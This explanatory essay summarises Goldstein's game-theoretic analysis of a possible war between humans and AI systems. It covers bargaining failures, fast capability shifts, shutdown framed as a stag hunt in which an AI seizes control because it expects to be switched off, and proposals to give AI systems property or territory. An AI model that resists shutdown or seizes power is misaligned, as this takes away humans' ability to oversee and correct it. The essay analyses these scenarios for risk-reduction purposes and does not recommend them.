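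As in Fearon's model, both sides would do better with a deal than a war, but Goldstein argues that humans and AI systems would have unusual difficulty reaching one. They would probably disagree about who would win. Test scores are a poor guide to how an AI would perform in a war, humans and AI systems have never fought one, and even the developers of AI systems understand little of how they reach decisions. The two sides might also interpret the same evidence differently. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of everything at stake. If humans think they have a 90% chance of winning and the AI systems think theirs is 50%, humans would demand at least 72% of the resources and the AI systems at least 40%, for a total of 112%. Goldstein adds that many people may refuse to believe that an AI could be a party to a bargain.

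Power could also shift very quickly, because AI systems may improve suddenly or help improve themselves. Suppose humans are the declining side in the earlier preventive war example, with the same stake and costs, and their chance of winning falls from 90% today to 40% next year. Fighting now is worth 8 points and peace at most 3.7, so they would attack. Peace is better only if their chance falls by no more than about 2 percentage points in the first year. Goldstein therefore wants to limit how fast AI capabilities grow and to prevent AI systems from improving themselves.

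Some deals would themselves shift power. AI systems that agreed to an off-switch would be weaker in every later dispute, as would humans who allowed AI systems to improve themselves. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes the decision to shut down an AI as a kind of stag hunt, in which the AI may seize control because it expects a shutdown, and humans may shut it down because they expect it to seize control.

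If war started, it might be hard to limit. Schelling observed that enemies often stop at obvious boundaries that both can recognise without negotiating, such as a river or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. These boundaries depend on the two sides being alike. Each side in a human war can spare the other's cities in the hope that its own will be spared, but AI systems may have no cities or civilians, and their data centres may be inside human cities. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one. If one side fights without limits and the other holds back, the first gets 0.3 and the second gets 0, so each side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

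Goldstein's argument depends on humans and AI systems being about equally powerful for long enough to bargain. If AI improves as quickly as he fears, the model could apply only briefly. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) covers the case where one side is much more capable than the other. It is also unclear whether AI systems would act together against humans, since they might have different goals or work for rival states.

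Goldstein suggests reducing the danger through better measurement, which would help the two sides agree about who would win, and through property rights and trade, which would give AI systems more to lose by fighting. More controversially, he suggests giving them a place in democratic institutions, or a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to respect. But land, money and votes would also make AI systems more powerful, so these measures could cause the shift in power that he most wants to avoid.
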